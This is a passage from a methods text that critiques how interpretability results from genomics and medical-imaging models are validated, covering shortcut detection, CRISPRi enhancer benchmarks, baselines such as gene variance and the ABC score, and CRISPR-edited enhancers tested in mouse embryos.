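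Better data can remove some shortcuts in advance. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each respond to one property of an image, such as its sharpness. If such a network can tell positive from negative images, that property is a shortcut in the dataset. COVIDx, an early public dataset assembled by computer scientists, contained shortcuts in sharpness and contrast, but three datasets curated by medical professionals did not. These networks can find only the shortcuts they were built to find. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* adds that shortcuts aren't limited to COVID-19 and that more data doesn't necessarily remove them.

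### Why agreement with known biology is weak evidence

Researchers often support an explanation by pointing to the parts that biologists already knew. If a list of genes includes several famous cancer genes, the unfamiliar genes on it seem more credible. How much more depends on how likely the famous ones were to appear anyway. By Bayes' rule,

odds afterwards = odds before × P(known genes appear | unfamiliar ones are real) / P(known genes appear | unfamiliar ones are not real)

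Suppose the two probabilities are 90% and 80%. Their ratio is 1.125, so a researcher who was 50% confident in the unfamiliar genes should become only 53% confident.

The second probability is often high because biologists tend to discover strong effects first, and a network reduces its error fastest by learning those same effects. Finding known features again shows that the network can detect strong signals, but the unfamiliar features are usually weaker. Known features may even appear without learning, as when Grundy's untrained networks produced gene lists that matched the right tissues.

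Some of the Alzheimer's study's agreement with known biology came from its design. Goodfire reports that the 11 measures involve both nerve and immune cells, and that some of the regions lie near genes already linked to the disease. But the researchers gave the classifier only regions they had chosen for their relevance to cell types involved in Alzheimer's. Goodfire also found that Pleiades represents fragment lengths around 167 letters in a distinctive way. This is the length of DNA wound around one nucleosome, plus the short stretch that links it to the next. Such fragments are common in anybody's blood, so a model that learns to reconstruct blood DNA would probably learn to represent this length even if the length had nothing to do with Alzheimer's.

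A single method can also reveal both known medical signs and shortcuts. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models* describes a method for showing which visual attributes affect a medical classifier. It recovered types of cataract and enlarged hearts, which doctors would recognise as relevant. It also found that eye makeup was associated with predictions of low haemoglobin, and underexposed X-rays with predictions of disease. Finding cataracts therefore doesn't show that the other attributes the method finds are medically relevant.

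A plausible mechanism is weaker evidence than it seems, because an expert can usually think of one once the feature is known. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* collects arguments for this, with examples from before AI. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible because they thought this would make cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. Drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats were expected to save people who had survived heart attacks, but they raised mortality.

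Expert judgement is more useful as a measurement than as an opinion on whether an explanation looks sensible. The pathologists in Monza scored slides without knowing the outcomes, so their scores could have turned out to be unrelated to survival. An expert who looks at a heat map and finds it sensible doesn't put that judgement to a similar test. Researchers can also make agreement with prior knowledge a harder test. Before looking at the explanation, they can list some effects that are well established but weak in their data, and then compare how many the trained network and an untrained one recover.

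## Comparing peaks with perturbation experiments already done

Past experiments can sometimes show whether changing X changes the outcome, which another cohort of patients can't. In genomics, laboratories have already silenced thousands of genes and stretches of DNA and published the results, so a researcher with a list of peaks can look up what happened without running a new experiment. The comparison still counts as independent validation if the model never trained on those results.

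### How a screen grades thousands of peaks

In a CRISPRi screen of enhancers, researchers silence many candidate enhancers, each in some of the cells, and measure the expression of nearby genes. Each candidate is paired with each gene tested against it. A pair is positive if silencing the candidate lowers the gene's expression, and negative if it doesn't. To grade a model, a researcher scores each pair by the height of the model's peak on the candidate when the model predicts that gene's expression. The researcher then ranks the pairs by score and checks how many positives are near the top.

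Gschwind, Mualim and colleagues (2026), in *An encyclopedia of human enhancer–gene regulatory interactions*, pooled earlier experiments on K562, a line of human leukaemia cells, into a benchmark of 10,356 pairs, of which only 471 are positive. Several choices made in building such a benchmark can affect a model's score as much as the model itself does.

One decision is which enhancer-gene pairs count as negative. If an experiment isn't sensitive enough to detect an enhancer's effect, the pair looks negative, and a correct peak on that enhancer counts as an error. Gschwind and colleagues therefore kept a negative pair only if the experiment had a good chance of detecting a 15% to 25% fall in the gene's expression. Weaker enhancers can still be counted as negatives. So can enhancers with a backup, like those of Otx2, because most screens silence one element at a time.

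Some positives are also misleading. If silencing an enhancer reduces the protein made from gene A, and that protein activates gene B, the enhancer will seem to regulate B. For a second set of experiments, in five cell types, Gschwind and colleagues weighted each positive pair by the probability that its effect was direct, so the 190 positives counted as about 157. *Mapping enhancer–gene regulatory interactions from single-cell data* uses the same kind of weighting.

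The ratio of negatives to positives matters because researchers usually want to know how many of the top-ranked pairs are real. Precision is the share of selected pairs that are positive, and recall is the share of positives that the researcher selects. Suppose a score selects 70% of the positives and 10% of the negatives. With four negatives for every positive, precision is 0.7/(0.7 + 0.4) = 64%. With ten it is 41%, and with 21, as in the K562 benchmark, it is 25%. The AUROC is the same in all three cases, so many papers report the AUPRC, the area under the curve of precision against recall. A random ranking has an AUPRC equal to the share of positives, which is about 0.05 in the K562 benchmark and 0.20 with four negatives per positive, so AUPRCs from different benchmarks are not comparable.

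Distance between enhancer and gene is the simplest baseline for any model. Most enhancers with a detectable effect lie close to their gene, while candidates occur at all distances, so ranking enhancer-gene pairs by distance alone already does fairly well. *Modeling nascent transcription from chromatin landscape and structure with CLASTER* notes that assigning each DNA variant to the nearest gene finds a remarkably high number of the true links. A model that has learned only that nearby DNA matters more would therefore also score fairly well. Researchers can remove most of this advantage by grouping pairs by distance and scoring each group separately.

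A more demanding baseline is the activity-by-contact (ABC) score, which multiplies two measurements:

ABC score ∝ activity of the enhancer × frequency of its contact with the promoter

The ABC score takes activity from DNA accessibility or from H3K27ac, a chemical mark found around active enhancers. It takes contact from Hi-C, an experiment that records which stretches of DNA lie close together in the nucleus. On the K562 benchmark, a version of the ABC score had an AUPRC of 0.56, and ENCODE-rE2G reached 0.66. Gschwind and colleagues trained ENCODE-rE2G, a simple model, on the CRISPR results themselves and tested it on chromosomes left out of training. With more kinds of measurement as input, the AUPRC rose to 0.61 for ABC and 0.74 for ENCODE-rE2G.

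### Enformer's peaks on distant enhancers

Earlier networks that predicted gene expression from DNA could use only the 20,000 letters on either side of a gene's start. In 2021, Avsec, Agarwal and colleagues introduced Enformer in *Effective gene expression prediction from sequence by integrating long-range interactions*. Enformer uses attention to reach 100,000 letters in each direction. They estimated that this raised the share of known enhancer–gene pairs within range from 47% to 84%. The correlation between predicted and measured expression across genes rose from 0.81 to 0.85. A repeat of the experiment would correlate with the original at about 0.94.

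The team computed two scores to see which DNA Enformer used: gradient times input, and the attention weights from each gene's start, averaged over all layers and heads. For several genes, both scores peaked at enhancers more than 20,000 letters away that CRISPRi experiments had confirmed. These examples could have been selected, so the team also tested the scores on every enhancer-gene pair from two K562 screens, which had silenced more than 10,000 candidate enhancers. Enformer's scores ranked the pairs about as well as the ABC score, and sometimes better.

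This result was impressive because the ABC score requires measurements from the cells being studied, while Enformer takes only DNA as input and was never trained on enhancer–gene pairs. But Enformer's training data did include gene expression in K562, and the gradient scores explained its prediction of that same measurement. The gradients also ranked enhancers better when they explained the prediction for the right cell type, which suggests that Enformer used different enhancers in different cell types. The attention weights can't show such differences, because Enformer computes one set of weights for all cell types.

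### A good ranking with effects that are too small

In *Current sequence-based models capture gene expression determinants in promoters*, Karollus, Mauermeier and Gagneur (2023) tested how much Enformer's predictions depend on distant DNA by masking the outer parts of the input and measuring how well the model still predicted differences in expression. With only 1,001 letters around the gene's start, about 0.5% of the input, Enformer explained two-thirds as much variation as with the full sequence. The outer two-thirds of the input added only about 1% of the total explained variation, although about 25% of the validated enhancers within Enformer's range lie there.

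That result alone doesn't prove that Enformer gives too little weight to enhancers, because most of the differences in expression between genes could come from their promoters. A better test is to change an enhancer and compare the predicted effect with the measured one. Karollus and colleagues first used data from an existing experiment that had combined 1,000 promoters with 1,000 enhancers on small circles of DNA. Enformer's predictions correlated with the measurements at r = 0.81 for promoter strength but only 0.137 for enhancer strength. Promoters accounted for 90% of the variation in the predictions and 54% of the variation in the measurements.

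Enformer was not trained on circular DNA, so the researchers also used the two CRISPRi screens that its developers had used to evaluate it. To simulate silencing an enhancer, they shuffled its sequence 25 times and averaged the predictions. In the laboratory, silencing a validated enhancer changed expression by a median of about 20%. Enformer predicted about 4%, and its predictions shrank too quickly with distance between enhancer and gene. For about 60% of the genes with a validated enhancer, it predicted no effect above 10% for any candidate enhancer, validated or not.

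A model can rank enhancers well and still estimate their effects poorly, because a ranking depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose two real enhancers lower expression by 30% and 20%, and two other candidates have no effect. A model that predicts 6%, 4%, 1% and 0.5% has an AUROC of 1, although its predictions for the real enhancers are five times too small. Karollus and colleagues confirm that Enformer predicts somewhat larger effects for validated enhancers than for other candidates, even after accounting for distance and the gene's expression. But only half the validated enhancers have a predicted effect above about 3%. A biologist can therefore use Enformer's peaks to choose which enhancers to test, but not to predict how much expression will fall.

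Enformer may underestimate the effects of distant enhancers because of its training data. Stretches of DNA that look like enhancers are about equally common at all distances, but fewer of them regulate the gene as distance grows. Suppose one in five similar candidates lowers expression by 20% when disrupted, and the others have no effect. A model that can't distinguish them minimizes its squared error by predicting the average, 4%, for each. If only one in 20 is real, the best prediction falls to 1%. This would explain why Enformer did much better on promoters, whose position it can identify. In an experiment that inserted binding sites for 133 transcription factors into two promoters, its predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.75 and 0.73.

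Karollus and colleagues also found that the original grading probably inflated Enformer's score because it ranked enhancer-gene pairs by the absolute change in predicted expression. If Enformer predicts a 5% fall for two genes with expression levels of 100 and 10, the absolute changes are 5 and 0.5, so the more active gene ranks higher. Screens also detect small percentage changes more easily in active genes, so those genes have more validated enhancers. Part of the agreement between peaks and screen therefore reflects which genes are easy to measure. With percentage changes, the ranking was slightly worse.

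### What newer models have changed

AlphaGenome takes a million letters of DNA as input, about five times as many as Enformer. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) evaluated its gradient scores on the K562 benchmark without training it on any CRISPR results. Its AUPRC was within 1% of the larger ENCODE-rE2G model's, which had been trained on such results. It clearly beat a ranking by distance, and it also beat Borzoi, another recent DNA model, especially for enhancers more than 10,000 letters from the gene.

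Adding AlphaGenome's scores to the larger ENCODE-rE2G model improved its performance at all distances. This is stronger evidence than a good ranking alone, because the model already had distance, accessibility, contact and dozens of other features. AlphaGenome's scores must therefore contain some information about enhancers that those features lack.

AlphaGenome and Borzoi both still underestimate the effects of very distant enhancers. Avsec and colleagues describe modelling enhancers more than 100,000 letters away as a continuing objective. *Predicting non-coding variant effects with AlphaGenome* (Murphy, Nagai and Koo, 2026) lists rigorous evaluation against distant perturbations among the open questions.

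Other DNA models have a much shorter reach. *The Dark Regulome* (2026) examines a model trained on DNA sequences alone, without measurements of gene activity. The researchers removed 30,448 non-coding elements one at a time and measured how each removal changed the probability the model assigned to the sequence around a gene's start. Elements within 10,000 letters had an average influence of 0.21 on the study's scale, and those further away had less than 0.001. The researchers note that this limit matches the scale of regulation close to promoters. But in Gschwind and colleagues' maps of 1,458 samples, only 24% of the predicted links between enhancers and genes are that short. If a model like this shows no peak on a distant element, that is not evidence that the element does nothing.

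### Gene variance as a baseline

Some screens silence genes instead of enhancers and measure how the expression of other genes changes. Researchers can use these screens to evaluate single-cell models such as Geneformer, where the equivalent of a peak is a strong attention weight between two genes. In *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability*, Kendiukhov (2026) used such a screen to test whether attention contains information that simpler statistics don't. The paper, published in July 2026, is the expanded journal version of the preprint that compared Geneformer's attention with known regulatory links.

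The main data came from a screen of more than 640,000 K562 cells. For each of 280 silenced genes, Kendiukhov ranked 1,999 other genes by their attention weight with the silenced gene, calculated from cells with no gene silenced. The weights came from layer 13, chosen in advance because it had done best on separate data from brain tissue. This ranking identified the genes that changed with an AUROC of 0.704, compared with 0.703 for plain correlation between the expression of the two genes.

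Three properties of the target gene alone did much better than 0.70: its average expression, its variance between cells, and how often the measurement misses it altogether. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.81 to 0.88, with variance the highest at 0.881. A gene's variance doesn't depend on which other gene the experimenters silenced, so it gives the same ranking for all 280 and can't contain any information about which gene regulates which. Variance still scores well because some genes respond to many perturbations, and because changes in variable and active genes are easier to detect.

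Enhancer screens have a milder version of this problem. In Gschwind and colleagues' data, 1.5% of enhancer-gene pairs were positive when the gene was active in all cell types, compared with 7.6% for other genes. The type of gene therefore helps predict whether a pair is positive, even without any information about the candidate enhancer.

Beating a baseline isn't strictly necessary for a score to be useful. A weak score can still help if it contains something that the baseline lacks. To test this, Kendiukhov trained one simple model on the three gene properties and another on the same properties plus attention, and compared them on silenced genes left out of the training:

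ΔAUROC = AUROC(gene properties + attention) − AUROC(gene properties)

Over 559,720 pairs, the gene properties alone reached 0.895. Adding attention changed this by −0.0004 (95% interval −0.001 to 0.000), and adding correlation changed it by −0.002. Kendiukhov stresses that a test with so many pairs would almost certainly have detected an improvement of 0.005. The pairs aren't independent, since each silenced gene contributes 1,999 of them, but the narrow interval still makes a useful improvement unlikely. The result was similar with a more flexible model, and when the target genes in the test were also new.

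The comparison with correlation alone would have led to a different conclusion in each experiment. The table gives AUROCs for layer 15 in the second row and layer 13 in the others. RPE1 is a retinal cell line.

| Experiment | Silenced or activated genes | Attention | Correlation | Variance alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K562, genes silenced | 280 | 0.704 | 0.703 | 0.881 (151 genes) |
| RPE1, genes silenced | 1,167 | 0.747 | 0.658 | 0.866 |
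| K562, genes activated | 77 | 0.55 | 0.65 | – |

In RPE1, attention clearly beat correlation because it was a better indicator of which genes change easily. The three gene properties together reached 0.942, and adding attention raised this by only 0.0001. A paper that compared attention only with correlation could have reported that attention captures regulation that correlation misses.

### Removing the regulatory heads

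Kendiukhov also tested whether Geneformer has specialised regulatory heads. He ablated the heads that best recovered known regulatory links and recalculated the AUROC for the screen. Ablating the top five, ten or 20 left it at 0.703 or 0.704, and ablating the top 50 gave 0.701, which was not a significant fall. Ablating 20 random heads lowered it significantly, to 0.697. Ablating the top-ranked heads did affect the network, changing its output 23 times as much as ablating the same number of random heads.

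He concludes that the information is spread over the whole network, but these tests may be weaker than they look. The baseline of 0.704 is the score of layer 13, which suggests that he read the attention from that layer after each ablation. If so, ablating later layers could not have changed the result, because layer 13 had already computed its weights. That would explain why ablating every head in layer 14 gave exactly the baseline score. It could also explain why ablating random heads did more damage than ablating top-ranked ones. Known regulatory links are easiest to recover from late layers, so many of the top-ranked heads probably lie there, while random heads come from all layers.

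A second experiment used scGPT, the other single-cell model in the study, and measured how well attention recovered known links after ablation. Ablating the 20 top-ranked heads lowered the AUROC by 0.039 in immune tissue, 0.046 in kidney and 0.101 in brain. Ablating 20 random heads lowered it by an average of 0.063, 0.077 and 0.067 in the same tissues. Here the ablations clearly had an effect, but there was no consistent sign that the supposed regulatory heads mattered more than random ones. The results for random heads varied a lot, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

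### Could the test have found a signal?

Finding no improvement is informative only if the test could have detected an improvement. Kendiukhov simulated 300 genes, of which 20 were transcription factors with six to eight direct targets each, and ran the same comparison. Adding the pairwise scores raised the AUROC by 0.45 to 0.52. When he shuffled the list of true targets, the change was between −0.04 and 0.06.

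The test can therefore detect a strong signal. The simulation was easier than the real screen because its genes were standardised to make variance uninformative, so the pairwise scores had to improve on a baseline near chance rather than the 0.895 baseline in K562. A simulation with informative gene properties and a weak signal between pairs would show how small an effect the test can find.

Attention did better at a second task, recovering regulatory links from TRRUST, a database of links with direct experimental evidence. Nine transcription factors had enough known targets in the K562 data. At layer 13, their average AUROC was 0.654 (interval 0.594 to 0.717), and all nine were above chance. Early layers were best at recovering proteins that bind each other and late layers at recovering regulatory links, though Kendiukhov calls this pattern exploratory. The recovery may not extend to other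 cells, since the average for 54 transcription factors in RPE1 was only 0.559, against 0.540 for correlation. The preprint had also shown that most of the K562 signal over all known links disappears after accounting for each gene's expression.

He also proposes grouping cells of similar state before scoring the links, because averaging over all cells dilutes a link that exists in only one kind. This improved the recovery of known links by a factor of up to 1.85. But according to the method's description, the scores within each group are correlations, so it is unclear how much of the gain applies to attention.

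The two tasks can give different answers because a regulatory link is not the same as a response to silencing. A cell may compensate for a silenced transcription factor, as it probably did for the missing Otx2 enhancers, so the target gene hardly changes even though the link is real. Biologists call such a link buffered. Conversely, a gene many steps downstream of the silenced one may respond strongly without being directly linked to it. Kendiukhov therefore limits the negative result to predicting which genes change, and leaves open the possibility that attention contains some information about direct links.

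Such information could be easier to detect if a researcher fixed the target and ranked the 280 silenced genes by how likely each is to change it, instead of fixing the silenced gene and ranking the targets. The target's variance would then be the same for every candidate, so ranking by it would give an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Any higher score would have to come from information about the silenced genes or about the pairing of silenced gene and target.

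### Successful reports and their baselines

Li, Ju and colleagues (2023) report that the attention weights of their model, CREaTor, can identify enhancers in a cell type it never trained on. CREaTor predicts a gene's expression from the candidate elements around it, using each element's DNA sequence and measurements of its accessibility, chemical marks and bound proteins. The researchers trained it on 19 cell types and tissues, excluding K562, then tested its attention weights for K562 against results for 1,859 candidates from three CRISPR studies. The AUROC was 0.834 and the AUPRC was 0.620.

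They compared CREaTor with four other methods: distance, H3K27ac divided by distance (an approximation of the ABC score), Enformer, and GraphReg, a network that also uses data on how DNA folds. CREaTor beat all four, and it beat the two simple scores within separate bands of distance. These are sensible baselines, and the results rule out the possibility that the attention reflects only how close an element is. The comparison with Enformer is less informative. To imitate a new cell type, the researchers used a version of Enformer's scores that was not specific to any cell type, but its K562 scores had worked better.

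Dividing the attention by the logarithm of the distance raised the AUPRC to 0.667, so distance adds something to attention. None of the four comparisons tests whether attention adds anything to a model that already has distance, the element's activity and the properties of the gene, which is the comparison that corresponds to Kendiukhov's test. CREaTor receives activity measurements as input, so its attention could partly reflect them. Attention also predicts the size of an effect only weakly, with a rank correlation of −0.269 between attention and the measured change in expression (negative because silencing a stronger enhancer lowers expression more).

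The baselines in *Central Dogma Transformer II* (Ota, 2026) are much weaker. The model combines Enformer's internal representation of the DNA around a silenced site with the expression of 2,361 genes in a single K562 cell. Ota trained it on cells from a CRISPRi screen and held out five silenced genes for testing. For one of them, the transcription factor GFI1B, 28 of the 100 genes with the most attention were also among the 100 with the largest measured effects, compared with about four expected by chance. Genes' gradient scores, averaged over the most affected outputs, correlated with their measured effects, with a mean r of 0.82 across the five held-out genes.

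Ota compares the results only with chance, calling a head-to-head comparison with other methods "ill-posed" because none has the same inputs and outputs. That may be a fair reason not to rank the model against other networks, but it doesn't rule out using gene variance as a baseline, which anyone can calculate from the unperturbed cells in the same dataset.

Variance is an especially important baseline here because Ota measures the effect on a gene as its average absolute change across cells, on a logarithmic scale. Suppose silencing GFI1B does nothing to a gene, and its measured changes vary around zero with a standard deviation of σ. If those changes are normally distributed, their average absolute value is still about 0.8σ, so highly variable genes will appear to respond strongly to any perturbation. If attention and gradients are also larger for variable genes, they will agree with the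 measured effects even if they capture no regulation.

The prediction task has a further problem. For each gene, the model has to predict

y = log₂((x + 1) / (m + 1))

where x is the gene's expression in the cell and m is its average in unperturbed cells. But x is part of the model's input, and m is a constant that the model can learn from the training data. It could therefore predict y from the gene's own expression, without learning how genes affect one another. Ota argues that the task forces the model to learn which genes influence which, but the formula doesn't require this. Shuffling the DNA input between silenced genes, or hiding each gene's own expression, would show how much the predictions depend on anything else.

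Ota also reports that the parts of the DNA with the most attention contained binding sites for CTCF, a protein that helps to fold DNA, 7.67 times as often as expected by chance. The DNA representation comes from Enformer, which had already been trained on data about where proteins bind. Ota acknowledges this and points out that the new layers after Enformer transform the representation. An untrained-model control, with random weights in the new layers and the same Enformer input, would test whether training those layers produced the peaks.

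Ota's analysis closest to the actual experiment, setting a gene's expression to zero in the model's input, gave the weakest result. The predicted changes had a correlation of only about 0.07 with the measured ones. Ota attributes this to zero lying far outside the training data, while gradients test only small changes around realistic values. This may be right, and an easy check would be to lower the gene's expression only as far as CRISPRi lowered it in the training cells. If the correlation stayed near zero, the unrealistic input could not be the reason.

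## Designing a new perturbation experiment

Published screens mostly silence whole genes or whole enhancers, one at a time. An explanation of a sequence model is often more specific, for example that two motifs work better 20 bases apart than 60. If no existing dataset varies the spacing between those motifs, a researcher has to change it and measure the result.

### Why setting a variable by hand helps

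A cheaper approach is to compare natural enhancers where the motifs happen to be close together with others where they are far apart. But such enhancers may also differ in other ways, such as how many other proteins bind them. Let X be the feature of interest, U a confounder and Y the outcome, and suppose that

Y = βX + γU + noise

Here β is the effect of changing X, which is what the researcher wants to know. Fitting a straight line to natural enhancers instead gives a slope of

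β + γ × Cov(X, U) / Var(X)

where the covariance Cov(X, U) measures how closely U rises and falls with X, and Var(X) is the variance of X. More enhancers would make the slope more precise but would not remove the second term. In the earlier example of a marker that predicts an outcome and does nothing, β is 0 and the second term is 0.8, so the confounder produces the whole association.

Setting X at random makes its covariance with U zero on average, so the slope is β. Comparing an edited enhancer with its unedited version has a similar effect, because the rest of the enhancer stays the same. Neither method requires the experimenter to measure U or even suspect that it exists, whereas statistical adjustment only works for measured confounders.

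The argument assumes that the change affects Y only through X. An edit that moves a motif but also creates a binding site for another protein introduces a new confounder, so the change should be as small as possible. The experimenter should also measure something that ought to stay the same, which can reveal side effects. X should be changed in both directions, because damage to an enhancer can easily lower activity but rarely raises it. Replicates are needed to show how much the measurement varies without any change. The experimenter should write down the prediction before the experiment starts.

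The choice of readout matters too. In *Toward trustworthy virtual cells*, a review of models that simulate cells, Li, Aziz and colleagues (2026) warn that a model trained and tested only on RNA data can look convincing because it reproduces the kind of data it was trained to predict. They recommend also testing it on a different kind of measurement, such as cell shape or survival.

### From contribution scores to an edited enhancer

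*Interpreting regulatory mechanisms of Hippo signaling through a deep learning sequence model* (Dalal, McAnany and colleagues, 2025) tested an explanation from a trained network in living embryos. The researchers studied the Hippo pathway, a chain of signals that helps cells in an early mouse embryo respond to their position. Cells on the outside turn the pathway off. The protein YAP1 then enters the nucleus and attaches to TEAD4, a transcription factor that binds the Tead motif. Many cell types use this pathway to activate different enhancers, and the researchers wanted to know what in the DNA determines which enhancers are activated.

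Researchers measured where YAP1, TEAD4 and three other proteins bind in trophoblast stem cells, which resemble the embryo's outer cells, and trained BPNet to predict the measurements from DNA sequence. The contribution scores suggested that YAP1 binds a Tead motif more strongly when a motif for the transcription factor TFAP2C is nearby. The scores fell by about 4% for every 10 extra DNA letters between the motifs. Motifs for CDX2 and GATA3 showed no such effect, although trophoblast cells need both proteins.

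Dalal and colleagues then placed the motifs in random sequences. A close Tfap2c motif raised the predicted binding of TEAD4 and YAP1 more than 2.5-fold, while a Tead motif raised the predicted binding of TFAP2C less than 1.5-fold. The hypothesis therefore included a direction (TFAP2C helps TEAD4 and YAP1 bind more than they help it) as well as a distance between the motifs.

BPNet predicts binding, not enhancer activity, so activity could serve as an independent readout. The regions with the most YAP1 binding also had the strongest marks of active enhancers, which gave the team reason to expect a connection. To test for one, they put a 200-letter enhancer from near the gene Bmp7 beside a gene for luciferase, an enzyme that produces light. They broke each motif by changing only the two letters that contributed most to the prediction. Breaking either motif strongly reduced the light, and breaking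 both almost eliminated it. With both motifs intact, activity was greater than the sum of what each produced alone.

Next, they changed the distance between the Tfap2c and Tead motifs. In an enhancer near the gene Rin3, the motifs were 20 letters apart. The team added a Tead motif 60 letters from the Tfap2c motif and disabled the original Tead motif. BPNet predicted weaker TEAD4 binding, and the reporter's activity fell. In two other enhancers, near Dst and Adcy7, they moved the motifs closer together and activity rose. These increases make it unlikely that the drop in the Rin3 enhancer was caused only by damage from the edit.

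A reporter is a small circle of DNA, so the team also used CRISPR to make the same change to the Rin3 enhancer in the cells' own genome. The edit reduced TEAD4 binding there, along with the activity mark H3K27ac and the amount of RNA polymerase II, the enzyme that copies genes into RNA. Other enhancers did not change, so the edited cells had not simply lost TEAD4 or become less active overall.

The edited cells had two other small DNA changes within 500 letters of the original motif. Dalal and colleagues accepted these changes because BPNet predicted that they would have no effect, but BPNet was also the network whose explanation they were testing. A second, independently edited cell line would be a better check. Besides changing the distance, moving a motif overwrites the letters at the new position and gives the motif new neighbours. Inserting a scrambled motif at the new position would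 test for effects of the overwriting. The results agreed across three different enhancers, where the motif landed among different letters each time, which already makes it less likely that overwriting or new neighbours explain them.

### A weak motif with too much activity

BPNet also revealed a double motif, two Tead motifs a fixed distance apart, which standard methods often miss because its sequence varies so much. Dalal and colleagues replaced the strong single Tead motif in an enhancer near the gene Cited2 with either a strong or a weak version of the double motif. BPNet predicted that the strong version would greatly increase TEAD4 binding, and reporter activity rose more than eightfold. It predicted less binding at the weak version than at the original motif, but activity rose about 1.9-fold.

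The researchers conclude that even a weak double motif is highly active "despite lower TEAD4 binding", but BPNet only predicted the lower binding, and they don't report measuring it. BPNet may have underestimated how strongly TEAD4 binds this motif. Or the prediction may be right, and activity may depend on more than the amount of TEAD4 bound. For example, two neighbouring TEAD4 molecules might recruit YAP1 more effectively than one. Binding on the reporter's small DNA circle may also differ from binding in the genome, where BPNet's training data came from.

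Editing the weak double motif into the genome and measuring TEAD4 binding, YAP1 and activity there would help to separate these possibilities. If TEAD4 binding rose, BPNet's prediction was wrong. If TEAD4 binding fell while YAP1 and activity rose, that would support better recruitment of YAP1. If TEAD4 binding and activity both fell, the reporter result was misleading. The team found the mismatch only because they measured something other than binding. It also weakens their general assumption that predicted binding is a proxy for enhancer activity.

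### The edited enhancer in an embryo

For the last test, the team edited an enhancer near the gene Ezr, replacing its single Tead motif with a strong double one. TEAD4 binding in the edited cells matched BPNet's prediction. Enhancer activity rose about 1.5-fold in a reporter assay, and the cells made moderately more Ezr RNA. The researchers then fluorescently labeled the edited cells, merged them with early mouse embryos and counted Ezr RNA molecules once the embryos had formed a distinct outer layer.

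Edited cells in the outer layer had more Ezr RNA. Unedited stem cells that went through the same procedure did not, so the procedure was not the cause. Some edited cells had lost their outer-cell identity, and they showed no increase either. The hypothesis predicts this, because YAP1 is in the nucleus only in outer cells. But the experimenters did not control which cells lost that identity, and those cells differ from outer cells in much more than YAP1. Keeping YAP1 out of the nucleus in edited outer cells would be a more direct test.

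Dalal and colleagues simulated the movements of atoms in two TEAD4 molecules to find out how the molecules might cooperate on the double motif. The molecules touched only weakly, and the contacts kept forming and breaking. The contact covered 112 square ångströms on average, compared with 2,466 for JUN and FOS, two proteins that join before they reach the DNA. Adding or removing one letter between the two halves of the motif weakened the contact. The researchers caution that such a simulation can seem more accurate than it is.

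The table shows how each stage relates to the four claims a researcher might make about a feature.

| Evidence | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Contribution scores and motifs in random sequences | 1. The network's output depends on the motifs and their distance |
| Predictions on chromosomes left out of training | 2. The patterns the network learned, taken together, predict binding in new DNA |
| Broken and moved motifs in reporters | 3. Changing the motifs changes activity, at least on a small circle of DNA |
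| Edited Rin3 and Ezr enhancers | 3. Changing the motifs changes binding and activity in the genome |
| Edited cells in embryos | 3. The double motif raises Ezr expression in an embryo's outer cells |
| Simulated TEAD4 molecules | 4. A plausible mechanism for the double motif |

The fourth claim is still open for the Tfap2c motif. The flexible distance, up to about 150 letters, suggests that TFAP2C helps by disturbing a nucleosome rather than by touching TEAD4, but Dalal and colleagues call this mechanism "molecularly unclear". Their edits changed the DNA but left the TFAP2C protein in place. If researchers quickly remove the protein, TEAD4 binding should fall at enhancers with a close Tfap2c motif and stay about the same at those without one.

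### Two identical motifs with different effects

Weilert and colleagues used CRISPR to test their claim that a motif's effect depends on its neighbours. An enhancer near the gene Akr1cl contains two Sox2 motifs with the same sequence, one close to three other motifs and one further from them. Any difference in effect between the two must therefore come from their surroundings.

The researchers changed the same two letters in each motif, in separate cell lines. Breaking the distant motif lowered accessibility slightly, while breaking the well-placed one, which has close neighbours, lowered it more than threefold. Sox2 still bound the well-placed motif when the distant one was broken, but it did not bind the intact distant motif when the well-placed one was broken. A protein that binds the well-placed motif therefore seems to open the DNA at the distant one.

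At a second enhancer, near Btbd11, they broke a strong Sox2 motif, a weak Oct4–Sox2 motif, or both. Breaking both lowered accessibility by more than the sum of the separate effects, as their model predicted for cooperating motifs. The weak motif has five mismatches with the ideal sequence, so a search for good matches could easily have missed it.

The experiments can't show why the effects at both enhancers differed slightly in size from the predictions. For each mutation, Weilert and colleagues grew one cell line from a single edited cell and measured its accessibility twice. The two measurements can reveal noise in the procedure, but both would include the effect of any accidental mutation in that cell. Several cell lines per edit would help distinguish an error in the model from an effect peculiar to one cell line. The results support the predicted order of the effects better than their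 exact sizes, and only at two places in the genome.

### Testing the explanation or only the prediction

An experiment can confirm a model's prediction without testing the explanation for it. Taskiran, Spanier and colleagues (2023), in *Cell-type-directed design of synthetic enhancers*, tested both to some extent. They started with random DNA and repeatedly made the single-letter change that most increased a network's prediction of activity in Kenyon cells, a type of neuron in the fruit fly brain. After 10 or 15 changes, they put 13 of the sequences into living flies. Ten were active in Kenyon cells. In the other three cases, the Kenyon cells may have been missing.

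This shows that the network can predict which sequences work. According to the explanation, certain motifs activate the enhancer and others repress it. To test the repressing motifs, the researchers added repressor sites between the activating motifs of six working enhancers, leaving the activating motifs intact. All six enhancers lost their activity. The researchers also placed three activating motifs in random DNA and found that a stretch of only 49 letters could work as an enhancer. Such a short stretch is a strong test of the explanation because it has little room for anything the explanation leaves out.

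In *A perturbation proteomics-based foundation model for virtual cell construction*, Sun, Qian and colleagues trained a model, ProteinTalks, on more than 38 million protein measurements from perturbed breast cancer cells. They report that interpreting the model reveals proteins associated with drug resistance. SHAP scores can rank such proteins, but the direct test of a candidate such as the enzyme AKR1C3 is a knockdown, which reduces the amount of the protein in the cell.

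If the protein causes resistance, the drug should kill more cells after the knockdown. But the knockdown may also harm cells without the drug, so the experiment needs to test cells with neither treatment, each treatment alone, and both together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of cells survive the knockdown alone and 60% survive the drug alone. If the effects are independent, 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% should survive both. Survival of 24% would suggest that the protein had been protecting cells from the drug, while 48% would mean only that the knockdown made cells less healthy. Increasing the protein in sensitive cells should make them more resistant.

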